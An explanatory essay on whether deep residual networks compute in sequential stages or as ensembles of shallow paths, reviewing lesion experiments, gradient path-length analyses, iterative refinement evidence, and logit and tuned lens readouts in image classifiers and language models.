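# Do deep networks compute in sequential stages or in parallel shallow pathways?

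## What it means for a network to compute in sequence or in parallel

A deep neural network is a stack of layers. An input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, enters the stack as a long list of numbers. Each layer changes the numbers, and the last layer's output gives the answer, such as a label for the photograph or a guess at the next word. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal weights until the answers improve. Because engineers do not program what each layer does, researchers have to work out afterwards how a trained network reaches its answers.

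In a common description of deep networks, each layer builds on the output of the one before. In an image classifier, the first layers detect edges, later ones combine edges into shapes, and the last ones recognise whole objects. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, call this the representation view. If this view is right, a network with fifty layers performs something like fifty consecutive steps, and an explanation such as "first it worked out A, then B, then C" describes what happened inside the network. But the same layers could also perform many short computations in parallel, with the results added together at the end. A step-by-step explanation would then not describe how the network reached its answer.

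The number of layers in a network is not enough to determine whether it computes in sequence or in parallel. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) points out that the layer count only limits how many sequential steps a network can take, and a trained network may use fewer. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) compared transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) of several depths, all trained on the same data. Above a minimum depth, the networks tended to do the same computation more gradually, spreading it across all their layers.

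### Layers that add to a running sum

The question became pressing with residual networks, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2015 and whose basic design modern language models share. In an older network each layer replaces its input with something new. In a residual network a shortcut, the skip connection, carries the input past the layer unchanged, and the layer only adds to it. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, write this as

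y_i = y_(i−1) + f_i(y_(i−1))

Here y_(i−1) is the state that arrives at layer i, f_i(y_(i−1)) is what the layer computes from that state, and y_i is the state it passes on. The added term is the layer's write. The running sum, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. The unit between two additions is usually called a block in image networks and a layer in language models.

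Removing f_i from the equation leaves y_i = y_(i−1), so the state passes unchanged to the next layer. An input can therefore be thought of as taking many paths at once, each entering some layers and skipping others. A network of n layers contains 2^n such paths.

The running sum also makes neighbouring states look alike. The states after layers 30 and 31 share thirty writes, so they will resemble each other even if layer 31 does something entirely new. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) measures this similarity on a scale from 1, when all the states in a network of L layers are alike, to L, when they are unrelated. If every layer wrote in a direction unrelated to all the others, which is as varied as writes can be, the measure would be 2L/(L+1). That is about 1.94 for 32 layers and stays below 2 at any depth. Fifteen of the sixteen language models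 they examined scored lower still, largely because real writes are correlated. Gahtan and colleagues warn against concluding from such scores that a model leaves most of its layers unused.

### Three accounts of what the layers do

Veit and colleagues proposed that a residual network resembles an ensemble, a set of models whose answers are averaged so that their separate mistakes partly cancel. On the ensemble-averaging account, many layers or paths do similar work with different errors. *On residual network depth* (2025) notes that the comparison is loose, because the paths run through the same layers and share their weights, whereas the members of a true ensemble are independent.

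Greff and colleagues proposed iterative refinement, in which the first block in a group makes a rough estimate of some set of features and the following blocks improve the estimate of those same features. In their formal version, the average error is zero at every block, and only the spread of the errors shrinks. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, describe a similar idea called "procedural assembly", in which the layers take small steps along a smooth curve, much as a computer calculates the orbit of a planet.

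In composition, as on an assembly line, a later layer computes something new from a result that an earlier layer produced. The three accounts imply different results when someone interferes with a trained network or looks inside it.

| Account | Remove a layer | Swap two layers | Read the answer partway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble averaging | Slightly more error, growing smoothly as more layers go | Little change | A noisy answer that steadies as writes accumulate |
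| Iterative refinement | Some loss of precision | Little change if the two make similar corrections, more if a coarse and a fine one trade places | A rough draft early on, closer at each layer |
| Composition | Failure of whatever needed the lost result | Failure, since the later step runs before its input exists | Intermediate results first, the answer only near the end |

Removing or swapping layers is a good way to detect composition but a poor way to tell averaging from refinement. To separate those two, Liu and colleagues suggest comparing the directions of updates from one layer to the next, which should be similar if the layers refine along a smooth curve and nearly unrelated if they average out independent errors. They also expect that, under composition, easy inputs should need fewer layers, so their representations should stop changing earlier than those of hard inputs.

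Different parts of a network can belong in different rows of the table. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, found image networks in which the first blocks changed the state drastically and the later ones only refined it. Greff and colleagues expect refinement within a stage (a run of blocks that work at the same image resolution) and a new level of features at the start of the next. In language models, Liu and colleagues found that the first and last layers behave differently from those in between. They also allow that layers may form functional groups, in which several layers share one job and average out their errors, while the groups build on one another. Such a network would compute in stages but still work after losing almost any single layer.

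### Measuring whether one layer depends on another

"Building on an earlier result" can be made exact for two layers. Kim and Lim compare what the later layer writes after the earlier one has acted with what it writes when the earlier one is missing. Let h be the state that enters the pair, and let g1 and g2 be the two writes (the f of the residual equation). The dependence is

d = g2(h + g1(h)) − g2(h)

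In a real network, h and d are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses single numbers. The state starts at h = 1. The first layer writes a copy of what it reads, g1(h) = h, and the second writes only the excess over 1.5, g2(h) = max(0, h − 1.5). In sequence, the first layer writes 1, which raises the state to 2, and the second then writes 0.5, so the result is 2.5. In parallel, both layers read the original 1, so the first writes 1, the second writes 0, and the result is 2. The difference is d = 0.5, which the pair produces only when the second layer reads the state after the first has changed it.

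Now suppose the second layer writes 0.5 whatever it reads. The layers give 2.5 both in sequence and in parallel, and d = 0, because the second layer's output doesn't depend on the first's. Their order still matters, because the first layer's output depends on what it reads. If the order is reversed, the state goes from 1 to 1.5 and then doubles to 3. Order stops mattering when neither layer's output depends on the other's, for instance if the first always writes 1 and the second always writes 0.5.

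A large d can arise without composition. Suppose each of two layers adds whatever is needed to bring the state to 3. Starting from 1, the first layer adds 2 and the second adds 0. Without the first layer, the second would have added 2, so d = 0 − 2 = −2, a strong dependence. Yet the second layer makes nothing new from the first layer's result, and the answer is still 3 if either layer is removed. Refinement can produce this pattern. The dependence term distinguishes sequential from parallel work, but identifying the kind of sequential work requires other evidence. Kim and Lim extend the term to three or more layers, which matters later.

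### Lesions, lenses and patches

To lesion a trained network, researchers remove, reorder or alter part of it and see what changes. If performance collapses, it may mean that later layers have lost a result they need, or only that they now receive inputs unlike any in their training. Damaging an important part may also have only a mild effect. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and gradually weakened the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict. Of the 81 later components they tracked, 52 acted as counterweights, opposing those neurons in proportion to their signal, even in the undamaged model. Reducing the signal also reduces this opposition, so the output drops by less than the neurons had contributed.

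The logit lens shows what a language model would predict if it stopped after an earlier layer. It takes the model's output step, which normally turns the final state into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and applies it to the state after that earlier layer. This can work because all layers add to the same running sum, but nothing guarantees it. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found that the lens produced implausible words on some models, and they trained a small correction for each layer to fix this. For properties other than the next word, researchers train a probe, a separate small classifier that predicts the property from the state.

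Activation patching tests whether an internal state affects a network's answer. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs with different answers, copies one internal state from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer moves towards the first. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the clean state it replaces is necessary. A patch that doesn't change the answer is hard to interpret, since the copied value may not fit its new surroundings or, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also cautions, several redundant circuits may do the same job.

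Patching is needed because a network may never use information that a probe can read from it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a tiny network that adds three numbers. Of its three internal units, the first holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the last number alone. For the input 1, 2, 3, the units contain 3, 6 and 3. The output depends only on the second unit, because the other two have a weight of zero. A probe on the first unit would still find the partial sum every time, which could wrongly suggest that the network first adds 1 and 2 and then adds 3 to the result.

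Patching shows that the step-by-step account is wrong. When the network runs on 4, 5, 6, the first unit contains 9. If the network computed step by step, copying that 9 into the first unit during the run on 1, 2, 3 would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12, but the output stays at 6.

Trained networks show the same gap between what a probe can read and what affects the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a twelve-layer image model that counts objects. In its final layers, a probe could read the total with over 90% accuracy from the parts of the state that correspond to individual objects, yet patching those parts did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the total was hard to read, but patching changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that in language models, removing features that only the probe relies on disrupts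 the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. A probe may also detect only a correlate of the property, such as how common a word is when the target is its part of speech, an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises using probes only to generate hypotheses, which seems right for the logit lens as well.

### When an explanation in steps is true

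A reasoning trail explains an output as the end of an ordered series of intermediate conclusions, such as "It added 1 and 2, got 3, and then added 3." A trail can be valid arithmetic or sound logic and still not describe how the network produced the answer. To describe the network accurately, a trail should pass four tests.

1. The intermediate result is represented. Some internal state carries it, and a lens, a probe or a similar method can find it. The tiny adding network passes.

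2. The result appears before whatever the network builds on it. If the partial sum became readable only after the total, it could not have been a step towards the total. An early draft of the final answer does not count either, because refinement produces such drafts without any separate conclusion along the way.

3. Changing the result changes the answer accordingly. The word "accordingly" matters, since many kinds of damage will alter an output. Replacing a partial sum of 3 with 9 should turn 6 into 12 and not into some other number. The test can come out either way in trained networks: Geiger and colleagues applied it to two models of logical inference, and one partly followed the proposed steps while the other showed no sign of them.

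4. This route, and not a parallel one, carries most of the effect. A successful patch shows that a state can steer the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises the habit of then describing that state as the mechanism, since other pathways may be equally capable of producing the behaviour.

The last test is a matter of degree, and it is the one researchers most often skip. In the true-or-false experiment of Ahmad and colleagues, switching the one or two central neurons to their opposite setting removed 53 to 57 percent of the models' margin in favour of the right verdict. That is slightly more than half, so an explanation that mentioned only those neurons would pass the test while leaving over 40 percent of the margin unexplained.

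## Removing blocks from an image classifier

The idea that a deep network might work like a collection of shallow ones comes from an experiment on image classifiers. In *Residual Networks are Exponential Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single blocks from a trained residual network and found that it classified images almost as well as before. Some conference reviewers thought the title claimed too much, and the paper was published with the weaker claim that residual networks "behave like" ensembles.

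### Eight paths through three blocks

Applying the residual equation three times gives the output of a three-block network as a sum of four terms:

y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_1) + f_3(y_2)

Here y_1 is the input y_0 plus what block 1 adds, and y_2 is y_1 plus what block 2 adds. Veit and colleagues write both states in terms of y_0 and call the result the unraveled view. In the first term, the input follows a path that skips all three blocks, and in the second it follows a path that enters only block 1. Two paths end at block 2 because its input is a sum of two parts. One enters block 2 alone, and the other enters block 1 and then block 2. In the same way, four paths end at block 3, for a total of eight. Each path has a binary code, such as 101 for the path that enters the first and third blocks and skips the second. Each additional block doubles the count, so a network of 54 blocks has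 2^54 paths, or about 18 quadrillion.

A network without skip connections computes f_3(f_2(f_1(y_0))), which has only one path from input to output, and deleting the second layer breaks that path. Deleting block 2 from the residual network removes the four paths that go through it and leaves the other four.

### Deleting and shuffling

Veit and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, where guessing gives an error of 90 percent. Their residual network had 110 layers, with two in each of 54 blocks and one at each end. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections. They then deleted each block or layer in turn, without retraining the networks.

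Deleting any layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. In the residual network, most deletions made no noticeable difference, but deleting a downsampling block, which reduces the image resolution between stages, raised the error modestly. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, but the downsampling blocks mattered more. This fits what Greff and colleagues expected, that each stage begins a new level of features. Jastrzębski and colleagues also found that removing early blocks sometimes does drastic damage.

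When Veit and colleagues deleted several blocks at random, the error rate rose smoothly with the number deleted. The intact network had an error of about 6 percent. Ten deletions raised it to around 20 percent, more than triple, though they describe this effect as slight. By twenty deletions, performance had dropped severely. They also swapped random pairs of blocks, leaving out the downsampling blocks, and measured how far the new order departed from the original. The error again rose smoothly with the amount of disorder.

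These results rule out a strict sequence in which every block needs the exact output of the one before, but averaging isn't the only remaining explanation. Greff and colleagues interpret the same results as a sign of refinement, since removing a block that only slightly improves an estimate would also do little damage.

A smooth curve is also weak evidence because it averages over many images. Suppose each image depended entirely on one block, and different images depended on different blocks. Deleting one of the 54 blocks at random would then make the network misclassify about 2 percent of the images, and deleting ten would make it misclassify about 19 percent. The average error would rise smoothly even though each image failed abruptly. Nobody proposes that networks work like this, but the curve alone would not rule it out.

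### Which paths carry the gradient

The word "shallow" in the title is based on a separate argument about training. A training algorithm compares the network's answer with the correct one, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It uses the result, called the gradient, to adjust the weights. At each block the gradient has two routes back, through the block or along the skip connection, so it also travels along 2^n paths.

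The length of a path is the number of blocks it enters. A 54-block network has C(54, x) paths of length x, the number of ways to choose x blocks out of 54. Path lengths follow a binomial distribution centred on 27, and more than 95 percent of paths have lengths between 19 and 35.

To measure how much gradient paths of a given length carry, Veit and colleagues ran a batch of images forward through the whole trained network. In the backward pass, they sent the gradient through that many randomly chosen blocks, used only the skip connections of the rest, and measured the gradient that reached the input. They repeated this 1,000 times for each length. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially as paths grew longer. They then multiplied the average gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length and found that almost all of the total gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which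 make up only 0.45 percent of all paths.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same range. If every block cut the gradient to a quarter, paths of length x would contribute in proportion to C(54, x) × (1/4)^x. The contributions would peak at 10 to 11 blocks, with more than 97 percent coming from lengths between 5 and 17. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (Littwin and Wolf, 2016) derives a similar rule from a model used in the physics of magnets. Under this rule, the dominant paths in a very deep network have a length of β/(1+β) times the depth, where β grows with the scale of the weights. A β of one quarter gives a fifth of the depth, again about 11 blocks out of 54. Littwin and Wolf also predict that β rises during training, so the dominant paths get longer as the network improves. They acknowledge that the independence assumptions behind their derivation do not hold.

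Veit and colleagues then retrained the network without long paths. For each batch they sampled 23 of the 54 blocks and skipped the rest, so path lengths averaged 11.5 blocks. This network reached an error of 5.96 percent, against 6.10 percent with ordinary training. The difference is 14 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, which is not statistically significant. Training evidently doesn't need the long paths. But the 23 sampled blocks still ran one after another, so the network could still be doing a good deal of sequential computation.

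The gradient measurements are even easier to reconcile with sequential computation. For example, the gradient along the path that enters only block 3 depends on how block 3 responds at the state y_2, which already includes what blocks 1 and 2 added. A gradient path can therefore pass through few blocks even when the forward computation used all of them.

*Wider or Deeper* (Wu, Shen and van den Hengel, 2016) clarifies the difference between training and computing. It defines "effective depth" as the number of blocks that gradients can pass through. In a network deeper than this, a late block sends no useful gradient to the earliest blocks but still receives their output, which Wu and colleagues describe as preprocessed input. The late block could build something new from that input, which would be composition, even though the training signal never travelled all the way back. Wu and colleagues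 consider this a poor way to train. Their best network had only 17 blocks and outperformed a 200-layer residual network on ImageNet.

### How many paths survive

Veit and colleagues also used path lengths to explain why the network tolerates deletions. If someone deletes d blocks from a network of n, a path of length x survives only if all x of its blocks are among the n − d that remain. The surviving fraction is

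C(n−d, x) / C(n, x)

With three blocks and one deletion, two of the three paths of length 1 survive, one of the three of length 2, and none of length 3. Long paths suffer most because they have more blocks to lose. For the 54-block network the formula gives these fractions:

| Path length | 1 block deleted | 10 blocks deleted | 20 blocks deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 10 | 81% | 10% | 0.5% |
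| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.035% | 0.0000003% |

Deleting ten blocks leaves about a tenth of the paths of length 10 but hardly any of length 27. Veit and colleagues argue that the network should already have failed if it relied mainly on the longer paths.

The last column is harder to explain if the network is an ensemble. Deleting twenty blocks leaves about 131 million of the original roughly 24 billion paths of length 10, or half a percent. If these paths were independent classifiers, averaging 131 million of them would be practically as good as averaging 24 billion. Yet the network performs badly after these deletions. Either the surviving paths must have errors in common, or the missing writes must have moved the running sum to values that the remaining blocks cannot handle. In both cases, the number of paths is a poor guide to how well the network will perform.

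### Are the paths separate models?

The paths of a residual network could work independently only if every block were linear, meaning that the block's response to a sum of inputs equals the sum of its responses to each input. Wu and colleagues pointed out that real blocks are not linear.

A layer's output can't always be divided among the paths leading into it, as the two layers from the earlier worked example show. The first layer adds 1 to a state of 1, and the second writes the excess over 1.5. The second layer receives 1 through the first layer and 1 from the path around it. Either input alone would make it write nothing, but together they make 2, so it writes 0.5.

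If the blocks are not linear, the three-block equation has four separate terms, and the equation for a 54-block network has 55. Wu and colleagues therefore describe a residual network as an ensemble that grows linearly with depth. Even this description overstates the ensemble's size, because the later members contain the earlier ones.

One reviewer of the paper by Veit and colleagues objected that the product (1+x_1)(1+x_2)…(1+x_n) also expands into 2^n terms, but few people would call it exponentially complex. The same reviewer suggested a simpler explanation for the lesion results: what each block adds is small compared with the sum over all blocks, so removing one changes little. The reviewer had confirmed in separate experiments that these additions are small. The review also suggested that the ensemble might be an "echo chamber", whose members all vote the same way. The lesion experiments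 did not measure whether the paths make different mistakes. Another reviewer complained that the paper never defined "ensemble". I find this objection the most damaging, because a loose enough definition would cover any network that survives losing a block.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, tested whether averaging the outputs of a network's sub-networks reproduces the full network's answer, as it should if they form an ensemble. They took two ImageNet classifiers, with 8 and 16 blocks, and ran them with every possible combination of blocks switched on or off, which gave 256 combinations for the smaller network and 65,536 for the larger. The average matched the full network's top prediction on 0.6 percent of images for the smaller network and 2.5 percent for the larger. Most of the combinations lack around half the blocks, so many of these sub-networks are badly damaged.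 But sub-networks that mostly fail on their own are hardly an ensemble in the usual sense.

Yan and colleagues then calculated how much of the output depends on blocks acting jointly. For two blocks, they took the output with both, subtracted the output with each one alone, and added back the output with neither. When the output is the final state, this equals the dependence d of Kim and Lim. For larger sets, they also subtracted the contributions of all the smaller sets within them. The squared contributions were greatest for sets of five blocks in the 8-block network and ten in the 16-block network, partly because there are far more medium-sized sets than small ones. If all sets contributed equally, the peaks would fall at four and eight. The measured peaks are slightly higher, whereas a collection of short, separate paths would produce lower ones.

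### When the ensemble view is nearly exact

*On residual network depth*, by Benoit Dherin and Michael Munn, puts the ensemble idea on a formal footing. They multiply every block's write by a number λ and expand the result in powers of λ. For a state z entering n blocks F_1 to F_n, the output is

z + λ Σ F_i(z) + λ² Σ F_j′(z) F_i(z) + terms in λ³ and higher

The first sum runs over single blocks, and the second over pairs in which block i comes before block j. In the first sum, all the blocks read the same z, so they work in parallel. The second sum contains F_j′, the rate at which block j's write changes when its input changes. This sum describes how later blocks react to earlier ones, and is a first approximation to the dependence d.

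Suppose two blocks, F_1(z) = z and F_2(z) = z², each add their output, scaled by λ, to a state that starts at z = 1. If λ is 0.1, the first block raises the state to 1.1 and the second adds 0.1 × 1.21, for a result of 1.221. If both blocks received the original state, the result would be 1.2, so the parallel description is almost right. If λ is 1, the first block raises the state to 2 and the second adds 4, for a result of 6. The parallel version gives only 3 because it leaves out the first block's effect on the second block's input.

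The theorem therefore supports the ensemble view when writes are small. An ordinary residual network has λ = 1, where nothing guarantees that the higher-order terms are negligible, although Dherin and Munn present the theorem as a proof that greater depth is equivalent to a larger ensemble. They concede that terms beyond the second order are hard to interpret.

Dherin and Munn's experiments give some reason to think that the higher terms are useful. Setting λ to 1/n turns the first sum into an average and keeps the higher terms small. On CIFAR-10, a 100-layer network trained this way reached 87.5 percent accuracy, compared with 89.0 percent for the larger value 1/√n. With 1,000 layers the gap widened, from 81.5 percent with 1/n to 86.8 percent with 1/√n. Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n may suppress the higher terms too much. The change in λ could also have made training easier in other ways,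 so these results are only weak evidence that the higher terms help.

### Training shallow networks on purpose

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) separately tested whether networks could do without long chains of blocks if trained that way. In *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, they skipped a random set of blocks in each training batch and used all of them at test time. On average, 40 of the 54 blocks in a 110-layer network were active during training. The network's error on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.41 to 5.25 percent. A 1,202-layer network trained the same way reached 4.91 percent, but a 152-layer network showed no gain on ImageNet.

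Huang and colleagues interpret the method as training an ensemble of networks with different depths. But they skipped early blocks less often than late ones, reasoning that later layers use the low-level features that early layers extract. This schedule consistently beat skipping all blocks at the same rate, as one would expect if later blocks build on earlier ones.

Veit and colleagues also deleted single blocks from a network trained with stochastic depth, which randomly skips blocks during training. This network tolerated the deletions only slightly better than the ordinary network, mainly because it relied less on its downsampling blocks. The ordinary network could already tolerate losing almost any single block, even though it had never been trained with blocks missing.

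*Multi-Residual Networks* (Abdi and Nahavandi, 2016) replaced depth with width. Each block contains several functions that take the same input, and their outputs are added together. These functions cannot use one another's outputs, so the only sequential steps are from block to block. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42 percent on CIFAR-10. Two published 110-layer networks with about as many weights had errors of 6.61 and 6.37 percent.

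Abdi and Nahavandi take this as support for the ensemble view. The result shows that CIFAR-10 doesn't require 54 consecutive steps, but a deep network could still solve the task differently from a shallow one. The match is also less close than it looks, because their own runs of the second 110-layer design gave an error of 6.02 percent. And depth stopped being replaceable below about 20 layers, so some of the computation apparently has to happen in order. An 8-layer network with four functions per block had an error of 9.28 percent, compared with 7.75 percent for an ordinary 24-layer network of the same size.

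### Lesions in other image networks

Later experiments show that tolerance to deletion varies widely. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) reports that a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet without some of its blocks had an error of 41.5 percent, against 34.7 percent for the full network. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) studied vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to patches of an image. These networks tolerated the removal of almost any single layer, much like the network in the 2016 experiments.

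Removing several blocks can do much more damage than removing one. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024), removing a random third of the blocks brought one vision transformer's accuracy close to zero, and the residual network in the comparison was even more fragile. But *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) found that another vision transformer, DINOv2, kept 98.4 percent of its accuracy after losing ten whole blocks.

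The same work compared two vision transformers, ViT-Base and DeiT-Base, that have identical architectures but different training recipes. Roughly twice as many blocks could be removed from DeiT-Base before its accuracy collapsed. Both networks have the same number of paths and the same distribution of path lengths, so the difference must come from what the blocks learned in training.

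## Reading the answer at every layer

Refinement can explain the deletion experiments without an ensemble. If all the blocks within a stage estimate the same features, as Greff and colleagues propose, each block after the first receives an already reasonable estimate. Deleting a block makes the next block's input less accurate, but still the kind of input that block learned to handle.

Suppose a feature should have the value 8, and each of four blocks closes half the remaining gap. Starting from 0, the blocks write 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and the feature ends at 7.5. With any one block missing it ends at 7, and with two missing at 6, so the error grows smoothly, as it would in an ensemble. But what each block writes depends on the blocks before it, so the second would write 4 instead of 2 if the first were missing.

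Swapping blocks should also do little harm, though Greff and colleagues expect some because a network could learn to depend on a particular order of refinements. They suggest that stochastic depth helps partly because skipping random blocks during training makes the other blocks less likely to depend on them.

### Estimates of the same feature

If a_k is the value of a feature after block k, and A the value towards which the feature converges, the condition that errors average zero at every block is

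E[a_k − A] = 0

If this holds for two consecutive blocks, the change from one block's output to the next must also average zero. Greff and colleagues tested the equation on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ImageNet network. The average error was close to zero in the first three of the four stages, but the last stage underestimated its features. In every stage, the spread of the errors shrank from block to block.

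The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody knows the true value of A, and the obvious substitute is the feature's value at the end of the stage. Measured against that value, even a feature that changed at random would show a shrinking spread. If each of six blocks added an independent random amount with a spread of 1, the difference from the final value would have a spread of about 2.2 after the first block and 1 after the fifth.

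Greff and colleagues reproduce more direct evidence from another group, a visualisation, though it covers only one filter (a detector for one visual feature). After the first block of a stage, the nine image patches that most strongly activated the filter showed three light sources and six shiny highlights. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed highlights. The filter had become more selective but still detected the same feature.

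### Why writes point downhill

Jastrzębski and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect refinement. Let L(h) be the loss, a measure of how wrong the answer would be if the classifier read the state h directly. Let g be the gradient of this loss, the direction in which a small change to h would increase it fastest. If a block's write F(h) is small, then

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h)·g

The dot product F(h)·g is negative when the write points against the gradient, and the loss then falls. Repeating the step for every later block gives

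final loss ≈ L(h_i) + Σ F_j(h_j)·g_j

Training reduces the final loss, so it pushes the sum on the right to be negative. Each block therefore tends to move the state in a direction that lowers the loss, much as a training algorithm moves the weights.

The approximation is accurate only for small writes. If the state h is 1 and the loss is (h − 3)², the loss is 4 and its gradient is −4. For a write of 0.1, the formula predicts a drop of 0.4, and the true drop is 0.39. For a write of 5, it predicts a drop of 20, but the state overshoots to 6 and the loss rises to 9.

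Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each block's write and the gradient in four kinds of residual network. The cosine is −1 when a write points directly opposite the gradient and 0 when the two are perpendicular. It was negative for every block and more so for later ones. In the last block of the 110-layer network, it was only about −0.1. The state there has 4,096 numbers, so two random directions would typically give a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, and −0.1 is far from chance. But only about 1 percent of the write's squared length lies along the gradient, and the derivation doesn't explain what the rest does.

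If the gradient runs back through the remaining blocks, a block's output can point in a direction that lowers the loss because a later block uses it, which would be composition rather than refinement. Jastrzębski and colleagues therefore also attached the classifier directly after each block of the last stage. The cosines between the blocks' outputs and the gradient were still negative, and accuracy rose gradually from block to block, which is better evidence that these blocks refine an existing prediction.

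How much the early blocks changed the state depended on the design. In two of the four designs, the first block added an update up to twice as large as the state it received, and removing that block was catastrophic. Early blocks changed the state less in the other two designs, which have extra layers between stages that transform the whole state. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that some part of the network has to form new representations, and that the first blocks do so when no other layer does.

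### Repeating the same block

If late blocks all make the same kind of correction, a network should be able to reuse one of them. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last block of a trained 110-layer network 20 more times, scaling down what it added to the state so that the state didn't grow out of control. Accuracy rose from 43 to 53 percent on borderline images, those that a small change in probability would push into or out of the correct class. But the test set had only about 51 of these, so the gain was roughly five images in 10,000. The average loss on test images got worse.

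They also trained networks in which the fifth and later blocks of a stage shared one set of weights. At first this worked badly, because repeating the same operation made the state grow uncontrollably. Giving each repetition its own normalisation settings, which rescale the numbers inside the block, fixed most of the problem.

| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
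| 38 layers, separate weights | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 110 layers, shared weights | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 182 layers, shared weights | 0.58 million | 6.97% | 29.33% |
| 110 layers, separate weights | 1.73 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

On CIFAR-10, repeating blocks recovered less than half of the advantage that the full 110-layer network has over the 38-layer one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, it recovered very little. The full network has three times as many weights, which could explain part of the gap, but late blocks evidently do more than repeat one correction.

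### Layers as steps in time

The arithmetic of a residual network closely matches that of taking small steps along a smooth curve. Given a rule for how fast a quantity changes, dh/dt = f(h), the simplest way to trace the curve is to step repeatedly from h to h + Δt·f(h). Each step has the same form as a residual block. In 2018 Ricky Chen and colleagues used this similarity to build neural ordinary differential equations, or neural ODEs, which replace the stack of blocks with a learned rate of change. A numerical solver sets the number of steps.

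The four blocks that each close half the gap follow the rule dh/dt = 8 − h in steps of 0.5. Eight steps of half that size would end at about 7.2 instead of 7.5, and with ever smaller steps the final value would approach 6.9. If a trained network worked like this, a deeper version would follow nearly the same curve in finer steps. Liu and colleagues tested this prediction against averaging by measuring how loss falls with depth.

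However, smooth change does not imply refinement. A network's state could change gradually while its early states contained nothing like the answer, just as a planet moves smoothly even though its position in March is not a rough estimate of its position in June.

### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

The logit lens is the language-model version of Jastrzębski and colleagues' method of attaching the classifier to earlier blocks. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and found that the intermediate predictions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, converged fairly steadily on the final one. The final state is the state at a given layer plus everything that later layers write, and the lens treats those later writes as zero.

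This can fail badly if the later writes have a large average, or if a layer represents information differently from the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that on one model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave certain words so much probability that its average prediction was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own at most layers. The average predictions of a small language model and one about 75 times larger differed by only 0.0068 bits. On two other models, in more than half the layers, the lens often returned the most recent input word.

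The tuned lens's correction for each layer has two parts, A and b:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

The matrix A translates the layer's representation into the one the output step uses, and the constant b stands in for the average of the missing writes. Training adjusts both to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The readout's predictions improve steadily with depth. Belrose and colleagues also erased some of the directions the lens used in the state, and found that the directions most important to the lens tended to be the most important to the model (a rank correlation of 0.89 in the case they plotted).

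### Guess, then refine

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens on four language models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B). They gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top prediction at every layer. They counted in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write.

The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia-6.9B, they accounted for more than 75 percent of the top predictions after the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. Around 80 percent of those early predictions had changed by the last layer, and first-layer predictions of rare tokens almost always changed. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine." In their account, a common word is the guess most likely to be right when little context is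 available, and later layers replace it as they gather information from the rest of the passage.

They also examined three kinds of task:

- On questions with fixed options, such as a four-choice exam or labelling a review positive or negative, the valid options rose to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the model. The later layers chose between them.
- On factual questions with answers several tokens long, the first token took the most layers. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached the top at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12.
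- In ordinary text, words such as "the" first reached the top at around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20.

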